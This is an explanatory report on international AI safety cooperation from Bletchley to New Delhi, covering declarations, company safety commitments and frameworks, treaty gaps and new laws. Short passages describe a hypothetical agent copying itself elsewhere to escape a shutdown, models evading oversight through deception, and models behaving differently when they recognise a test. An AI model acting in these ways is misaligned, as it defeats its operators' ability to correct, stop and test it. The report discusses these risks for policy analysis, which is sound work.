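# International cooperation on AI safety after the 2023–2025 summits, and why it stalled

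## What governments set out to cooperate on

International cooperation on AI safety is governments' joint attempt to deal with the dangers of the most capable AI models. It became a diplomatic effort of its own in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that the United States and China had both joined an agreement there on the need to work together. Three more summits followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended in at least one political declaration, which governments endorse without becoming legally bound.

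The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, and New Zealand joined a year later. In Seoul, leaders and ministers adopted separate texts, both reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China is not listed on either Seoul text. Published counts for Paris differ: the Indian news site ThePrint reported 58 countries besides the EU and the African Union, while Climate Action, a site on business and the environment, reported 61. For New Delhi, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and international organisations, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) added three that joined later.

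| Date | Host | Title | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU |
| May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
| February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | 58 or 61 countries, the EU and the African Union |
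| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | 88 countries and international organisations, soon 91 |

The number of endorsers roughly tripled, and the word "safety" was dropped from the title after the first meeting. The United States and Britain did not endorse the Paris text, but both endorsed the New Delhi one alongside China and Russia, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the New Delhi text as a set of voluntary principles, so the increase in endorsers does not indicate a stronger commitment.

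### Frontier models and their dangers

The Bletchley meeting was about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a journey. Governments at Bletchley included models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day, as well as narrow systems with comparably harmful capabilities, which could include a tool that only designs proteins.

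The frontier of AI moves every few months. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, accept this and define the frontier by capability alone. They set no figure for a model's size or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They also include AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. A compute threshold is easy to write into a rule but soon goes out of date. A definition based on capability stays relevant, but somebody has to test for that capability, and governments then have to agree on whose test counts.

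Misuse means that a person uses such a model to cause harm. Someone with no laboratory training might use one to get the practical know-how for growing a dangerous virus, which used to take years to acquire, or a gang might use one to break into a hospital's network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This is much weaker evidence than tests showing that the models would help. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, since AI companies' own security analyses describe criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in real operations.

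Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. For instance, a company might put an agent in charge of its servers and discover during a shutdown that the agent has copied itself to machines elsewhere. Ministers in Seoul similarly described models that evade human oversight by deception or replicate without permission. The evidence for this risk is thinner than for misuse. Qiao and colleagues judge that misuse already does tangible harm, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control remain poorly understood. Testing may not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release.

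AI can also cause harm by accident, without an attacker or a system that resists its operators. For example, if banks in thirty countries rent the same model from one supplier, a faulty update could make it block genuine payments in all of them on the same morning. This would count as an AI incident under Qiao and colleagues' definition, which covers any event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of property. Accidents got less attention in the early diplomacy than misuse and problems of control. Governments at Bletchley named those two explicitly, but referred to accidents only through a phrase about harm that might be "deliberate or unintentional". Six months later, leaders in Seoul listed monitoring safety incidents among the steps they might take.

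### Why act together, and why some governments hesitate

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". A strict law in France, for example, can keep a dangerous model off the French market, but it cannot prevent a person in another country from using that model against a French hospital, or do anything about a virus that someone has already released abroad. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make national laws even less effective, because even the developer's home government cannot control copies once they have spread.

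Competition makes matters worse. If one government makes its companies wait for safety tests and a rival government does not, the rival's companies gain ground, and so each has a reason to let the other go first. There is also the plain problem of not knowing what has happened elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues examined how prepared 24 countries were, using public information up to August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That is seven countries at most. (Confidential arrangements between governments would not show up in a study of this kind.)

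Not every government concluded that common rules were the answer. One reason for hesitation is timing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. They recommend no policy, but a cautious government can cite the dilemma as a respectable reason to wait. Another reason is sovereignty. Even at Bletchley, governments wrote that regulation should be "pro-innovation" and that countries might classify risks according to national circumstances.

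Poorer countries had a different complaint. In a speech in Paris, the UN Secretary-General warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, wrote in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that safety for the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential. A country with no frontier developer of its own may well see a treaty on frontier models as a way for others to protect their lead.

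The main question is whether national rules would together cover the danger. They largely would for a biased recruitment tool, because the harm occurs where an employer uses it and a local court can deal with it. For an engineered pathogen, or an agent that copies itself across borders, national rules are together only as effective as the weakest of them. A government can accept this and still doubt that a global agreement would hold.

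### Four kinds of agreement

Governments that want to act together can choose among agreements that bind them to very different degrees. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that consent to it, usually by ratification, a formal step that often requires a vote in parliament. A state that breaks a treaty is responsible to the other parties under international law, though there may be no court with the power to hear the case.

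A political declaration creates no legal duty to follow it, and the wording of the summit declarations reflects this. In the Bletchley declaration, governments "resolve" and "affirm", and in the Seoul declaration, leaders "express our shared intent". A government that ignores its own declaration risks embarrassment and perhaps less support for its next proposal.

A company pledge places no obligation on any state. The main example is the set of promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company that breaks its pledge faces only bad publicity, unless a national law covers the same conduct. That pressure can be weak. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given access to Britain's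 AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

A technical network links such bodies across countries so that their staff can compare test methods, exchange data and build evaluations together. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU stated their ambition to form one, but qualified the sharing of information about models with "as appropriate". Such a network creates no legal obligations, though an institute that stops sharing can expect to get less back. The advantage is that scientists can start work while diplomats are still arguing, because agreeing on how to measure a risk commits nobody to act on the result.

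### A binding treaty and what its drafters left out

One treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Each party to the treaty must adopt or maintain measures that keep the use and development of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also assess and document risks, give people a way to complain when an AI system has violated their rights, and consider whether to ban certain uses.

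Supervision is light. Each party reports to a conference of all the parties on its private and public sectors, first within two years and then periodically. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The text contains no penalties, and a party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

The treaty excludes national defence entirely and lets each state exempt activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exemption matters most for frontier models, because a developer trains a model and learns what it can do before anyone outside the company uses it. During that period, an agent might first escape its operators or a thief might copy the model. But the Council of Europe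 (2024) notes in the treaty's explanatory report that a system must in principle comply once it is available, including in its design and development, and that parties should still exchange information about risks that arise in research.

The convention's rules are less strict for private companies than for public authorities. A state may apply the convention's principles to companies directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do. Those measures can be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act.

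SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* calls the Council of Europe's treaty laudable in intent but weakened by the exclusions many nations needed before they would agree. That seems fair, although the treaty was never mainly about frontier risk. Its explanatory report says it is not intended to regulate AI technologies as such, and its articles do not require tests for biological or cyber capabilities or limit what a company may build.

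The Council of Europe's AI convention has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but only one ratification. That was by the EU, which is not a Council member state, on 15 May 2026. China did not take part in the drafting and has not signed. It could join only by invitation, after the treaty enters into force and with the consent of every party.

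### Four questions for judging the record

Summit texts, company pledges, a network of institutes and direct talks between two governments differ greatly in form, but they can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

American and Chinese companies build most of the frontier models, so whether those two governments take part matters more than how many countries do. A text endorsed by ninety governments would leave most of the danger unaddressed if neither joined, and an understanding between Washington and Beijing alone would cover much of it.

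The governments' promises varied in how specific they were. A specific promise names an actor, an action and a date, so it is possible to break. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the Seoul ministerial text as the first in which countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, levels of capability or risk beyond which developers should not build or release a model without further safeguards. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, so their progress could be checked against that date. The Bletchley resolution to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue" was so general that it is hard to see how a government could fail to keep it.

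A commitment counts as delivered if the thing governments promised now exists, whether or not it met the promised date. A new document qualifies if governments had promised a document, but a communiqué that only rewords an old aim does not.

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. A company's statement that it has tested a model is weak evidence, and a result that an outside institute can reproduce is much stronger. Qiao and colleagues found verification and compliance among the weaker areas in the 24 countries they examined, so it may often be impossible to check whether a government is keeping an agreement, even when it means well.

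The four answers can conflict, and averaging them would hide the differences. For example, the Council of Europe convention does well on legal form and has a procedure for checking compliance, but it does not include China and has not yet bound anyone in practice.

By this measure, cooperation has stalled if governments keep meeting and endorsing texts, but their promises become no more specific, promises with deadlines lapse, and outsiders gain no new way to check compliance. If the meetings themselves ended, that would be a collapse. A stall can also be partial, since government scientists may have a productive year while their foreign ministries agree on nothing. The claim that cooperation on shared obligations for frontier models has stalled would be false if, after February 2025, the United States and China had accepted a common obligation with a deadline and some way for each to check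 the other's compliance.

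## The promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, and which were kept

Governments and companies made their promises at the first two summits in five texts. Bletchley produced the Bletchley Declaration and a chair's statement on safety testing. In Seoul, leaders adopted one text and ministers another, and a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. China's government joined only the Bletchley Declaration.

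### What governments undertook at Bletchley

In the Bletchley Declaration, the participating governments set a two-part agenda for frontier AI risk. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, and each would develop its own "risk-based policies", working with others "as appropriate". They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Of these plans, only the meeting had a date, and South Korea hosted it that May. The resolution on research also had results, notably the *International AI Safety Report*.

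A smaller group met on the second day, without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one). The statement mostly describes what governments "plan" to do, which is to invest in public testing, share results with other countries where a company will deploy the model, if they can do so safely, and develop shared standards "in due course". Britain made the firmest commitment, having just launched its AI Safety Institute, which it wanted to be ready to test the models due out in 2024.

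The UK government described the outcome as a move away from letting companies be the only judges of whether their models are safe. But the published statement does not contain the promise of pre-release testing that Computer Weekly attributed to four developers. In it, company leaders "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing, but none promised to hand over a model by a given date. If they promised more in private, critics had no public wording to cite when most of the four were slow to give access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

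### What they added in Seoul

Leaders representing the same ten countries and the EU that had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley adopted the Seoul Declaration at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. They affirmed "our common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue", which commits a government to very little. They also called for interoperable rules, so that a company might use evidence prepared for one country's regulator to satisfy another's. China refrained from signing but did not rule out taking part later, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation.

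The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries were more concrete. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) said a model could be severely dangerous if it could evade human oversight or meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. The ministers also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries.

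China endorsed a common agenda at Bletchley. In Seoul it attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreements, the regulatory news service MLex (2024) reported. It therefore had no part in the only government text from the two summits that set a date for substantive work.

### A deadline for risk thresholds

The ministers set a deadline for their commitment on risk thresholds. One threshold could be a model's ability to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. If governments shared that threshold, a regulator in Ottawa could rely on a test from Seoul, and a company could not avoid the threshold by moving to another country.

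Ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the model capabilities involved. They also stated "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government called the plan a first step in a wider push for global standards. Computer Weekly reported it as a commitment to agree on thresholds collectively.

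The ministers had promised less than that. They aimed only to propose thresholds, which governments could consider and then drop. They did not describe the thresholds as shared or put anyone in charge of drafting them.

The governments that had met in Seoul appear to have published no joint proposal for risk thresholds by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The thresholds that did exist had been written by companies for themselves and were a poor basis for a common standard. Bengio and colleagues later found that they vary substantially and that, unlike in aviation or nuclear power, they typically include no explicit quantitative limit on risk.

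The governments missed their deadline, though strictly speaking none broke its word, because they had stated only an ambition. Companies had the same deadline for their safety frameworks, and more than half met it, at least in form. The difference probably has less to do with effort than with how many people had to agree. A company can write its own framework without asking anyone, whereas the ministers would have had to agree on what counts as a severe risk, how to test for it and whose test to trust.

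### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

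Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that originally signed the Seoul commitments. By December 2024, however, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, had signed a domestic Chinese set of commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found strong similarities between the two sets. The Chinese government's absence from the Seoul texts therefore did not mean that Chinese developers rejected the ideas in them.

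The companies made eight numbered commitments, which the UK government announced together with South Korea. Most of them leave the company considerable room.

| No. | What each company said it would do | Room left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Assessment before and during training, and the use of outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
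| II | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models are to them | It sets the thresholds itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by securing unreleased model weights (the parameters of a trained model) | It chooses the safeguards |
| IV | Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all | It judges whether its safeguards are good enough |
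| V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out commitments I to IV | No amount or measure |
| VI | Adhere to commitments I to V, and assign roles and resources for doing so | Accountability is internal |
| VII | Report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments | It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, its framework and its adherence | Outsiders need not take part, because the wording is "how, if at all" |

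Commitment IV is the most demanding because a company that kept it might have to abandon a model it had spent heavily on. No government made a comparable promise at either summit.

The companies also affirmed a list of current best practices, such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. Much of the list is open-ended. For instance, the companies promised only "to work toward information sharing".

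Outsiders can check two other promises much more easily. Each company said it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit, and would publicly explain any later changes to its approach and the reasons for them.

### Who published a framework

Safety frameworks are older than the summits. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal and dates the first company policy to September of that year. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted only four companies with frameworks in September 2024. In March 2025, a month after the Seoul deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve. The deadline was probably a large part of the reason for the eight additions, though companies could also see European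 rules coming.

That left eight of the twenty signatories. Six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Published counts of the defaulters differ because only some include these two companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including every Chinese signatory.

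The list has barely changed since. METR listed the same twelve companies and the same six absentees in December 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve developers with a framework in September 2026. Companies that missed the deadline therefore seem to have felt little pressure to catch up.

Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported nine days after the summit opened that most of the original sixteen had not kept every part of their promise. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list.

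### How good the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, and they scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and two colleagues reviewed the scores for consistency. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

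The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so low scores in a young field are unsurprising. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the typical company's shortfall therefore came from lacking provisions that another company had managed to write. G42 came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

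Under Seoul commitment II, companies were supposed to say which risks they would find intolerable, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

The companies did better on the procedures in commitment IV. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Their promises to stop were weaker. Meta would halt development only if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it might not have to stop if a rival's model were equally dangerous. xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". On commitment VIII, which concerns the role of outsiders, no company promised to let external evaluators write their reports without interference.

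These scores measure what companies wrote, not how carefully their engineers work or whether staff follow the documents.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026, including test results, public statements and survey answers. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D, while Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns, so another panel might well have been more generous. But SaferAI, using a different method, also found that no framework came close to a high mark.

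### What changed after publication

Companies said in Seoul that they would publicly explain changes of approach. Zhu's study comes close to testing that promise. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks and looked for changes to what a company had bound itself to do. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change.

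Across the eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of such changes were either missing from the account or mentioned only in general terms, and 30% were missing entirely. Google DeepMind, for example, once had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. A later version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates", and the company's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

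Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the stricter measure, companies left 70% of the weakenings out of their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. They also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. These counts give a new reporting duty the same weight as a lost promise to stop.

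Language models did the first round of coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases without a second human coder. When Zhu had other models recode a sample, most of the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure.

It is harder to say whether companies broke the Seoul promise, because they promised to be transparent and give reasons, which need not mean listing every edit to their safety policies. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments to act alone in version 3.0 of its policy, but its account does not mention 27 of the 86 changes in that revision, even in general terms. On a generous reading of the promise, it still kept its word. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the promise.

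### Accusations and answers

xAI has faced a more direct charge as well. Stelling and colleagues report that it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing them. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were also above the limits in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those limits. xAI could argue that a draft binds nobody, but the draft was what it had to show when the Seoul deadline arrived.

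Mistral signed the commitments in Seoul, missed the deadline, and still had no published framework in June 2026. When the Future of Life Institute gave it the lowest overall score of the nine companies, Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. It argued that businesses using such models can build in the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. This is a serious argument about how to achieve safety, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published framework, since the Seoul commitments contain no exception for open-weight developers.

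The most consequential accusation comes from the Future of Life Institute, which says the market leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make the pledge depend on what their competitors do.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But their support depended on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

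A reasonable argument for this position is that a company that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. But the promise the companies made in Seoul had no exception for competition, and each could keep it by itself. The new version depends on an international agreement that does not exist.

### Nobody to check

Britain and South Korea announced the companies' commitments but assigned no one to monitor them. The summits had no permanent staff to do it, because each host government provided its own secretariat and then handed over to the next. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a standing secretariat that would, among other things, follow up with companies on their promises.

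In practice, volunteers monitored the commitments. METR kept its list, the Midas Project ran a tracker, and SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and Zhu compared documents. Even the UN telecommunications agency's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) cited a civil-society tracker. Such groups can establish that a framework is missing or has been reworded, but they cannot see whether a company ran the tests it describes. Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standardised external audits that would confirm this.

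The reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process is a partial remedy. It is a voluntary questionnaire for developers of advanced AI, launched in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. Developers answer the same questions in seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

This makes companies easier to compare and gives the public a fixed text to quote back at them, but the answers are still self-reported. Participation is also weakest among the companies that outsiders know least about. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute examined, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted a report, and those three also had the best overall scores in its index. Being based outside the G7 may explain why the three Chinese companies had not, but Meta, xAI and Mistral are all based in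 G7 countries.

### From pledge to law

Some of the pledges have since become legally binding. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, if they materially change it, to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

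Incident reporting is also becoming a legal requirement. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under both laws, the limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

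The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A provider can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice, which is itself voluntary. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and send it each update within five business days, with a changelog. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Among the Seoul signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index, take-up looked like this in June 2026:

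| Seoul signatory | Published framework | Hiroshima report | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | Yes | No | Declined |
| xAI | Yes | No | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Signed |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No | No | No public position |

The laws can require safety measures that some companies did not adopt under the pledges. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it has signed the EU code, which requires developers of the riskiest models to show one to a regulator. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of an incident, but California law now requires it to report the most serious incidents.

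The voluntary promises largely failed as self-restraint, because the biggest companies loosened the pledge to stop once keeping it looked expensive. The promises were much better at producing documents. Twelve companies had written frameworks by the time California and the EU made them a legal requirement, so legislators could build on something that already existed. Crediting Seoul with the laws themselves would be too generous, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before companies signed the commitments there.

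The laws also share a weakness with the pledges, since a company still writes most of the standard a regulator will judge it by. In California, a developer that breaks its framework risks a fine, but one that rewrites the framework first may only have to publish the new text and its reasons. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise little. There is no sign yet that the new duties have made revisions easier to follow. Zhu found that, on the stricter measure, companies failed to disclose 60% of changes in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in those completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

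Two American states and the European Union each set these duties for their own jurisdictions. A company with customers in all three places could soon have to report the same incident to three authorities on three timetables, which falls short of the interoperable rules that leaders called for in Seoul.

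## The summits in Paris and New Delhi, and the turn away from frontier risk

The French government hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. In Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by then, but the French programme focused mostly on other subjects. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the main themes as innovation and investment, culture and creativity, environmental sustainability, and access to AI for everyone, including people in the Global South. CSIS considers the new name the clearest sign of a shift from safety to AI adoption. The programme is better evidence of that shift than the name, because the Seoul summit had also left "safety" out of its title and still produced the most specific promises of the series.

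Paris was also much bigger than Bletchley, which Britain had limited to 100 people from 30 countries. More than 1,000 participants came to Paris from over 100 countries. CSIS points out that this made consensus much harder but suited a host that wanted investors. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, and President Emmanuel Macron recommended running AI on French nuclear power. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and added €50 billion to a €150 billion pledge from European companies and investors. Like the new American government, French and EU leaders were treating AI mainly as a contest for growth.

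People who worried about frontier models met elsewhere in the city, where some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who had coordinated the first *International AI Safety Report*, attended many of them. Many companies had just published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but according to CSIS, none of them presented its framework at the summit, and they showed new products instead.

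### The Paris statement

Governments endorsed a short *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, its aims include a positive effect on labour markets and "reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance". The statement also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but it did not take up the thresholds.

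The endorsers agreed on few concrete measures. They would launch a public-interest AI platform and incubator to narrow the digital divide. They would also set up a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They agreed to pay more attention to AI's environmental impact, though CSIS found no substantial commitment behind this. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, no earlier summit had discussed AI's energy use.

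China endorsed the statement. Published counts of signatories range from 57 to 64, partly because some include bodies such as the EU and the African Union, and HCAMag's count of 64 also includes the Vatican. The total got much less attention than the absence of the United States and the United Kingdom. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to endorse the statement.

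### Why Britain and the United States refused

A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain had not signed because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The prime minister's office said the text did not reflect Britain's position on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025) and denied that Britain was following the United States. Five months later Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated the explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

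Some doubted the British government's explanation for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. His remark is compatible with the official account, because the government was complaining about what the statement left out. *The Paris AI Summit*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, argues instead that the refusal came from a wish to stay close to Washington and an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

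The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons, so accounts of its motives are second-hand. CSIS wrote that the United States reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI also mentioned the wording on diversity and inclusivity, but only as widespread speculation. Britain found the text too weak on security. If these accounts are right, the United States had nearly the opposite complaint, because it disliked the social and environmental aims that France had added. In these accounts, neither government rejected the text because of a demand for frontier safety.

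### Vance's speech

The nearest thing to an official American explanation is the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he told the other leaders, but about "AI opportunity". In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he sets out four positions:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
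- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship.
- AI should make workers more productive and create jobs.

Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". His main argument against safety rules was that when a dominant company asks for them, governments should ask whether they would benefit the public or the company. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and new firms often cannot, so a costly rule may protect the companies that are already ahead. He cited the EU's data protection law as an example because some small firms had found it easier to block European users than to comply.

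Vance did want "international regulatory regimes", but ones that would help AI develop instead of strangling it. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to work with allies to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. He also warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes. Near the end he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He left before von der Leyen spoke. In his closing address, Macron also favoured cutting red tape but said that regulation was still necessary for people to trust AI, the German broadcaster DW reported.

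### Disappointment and approval

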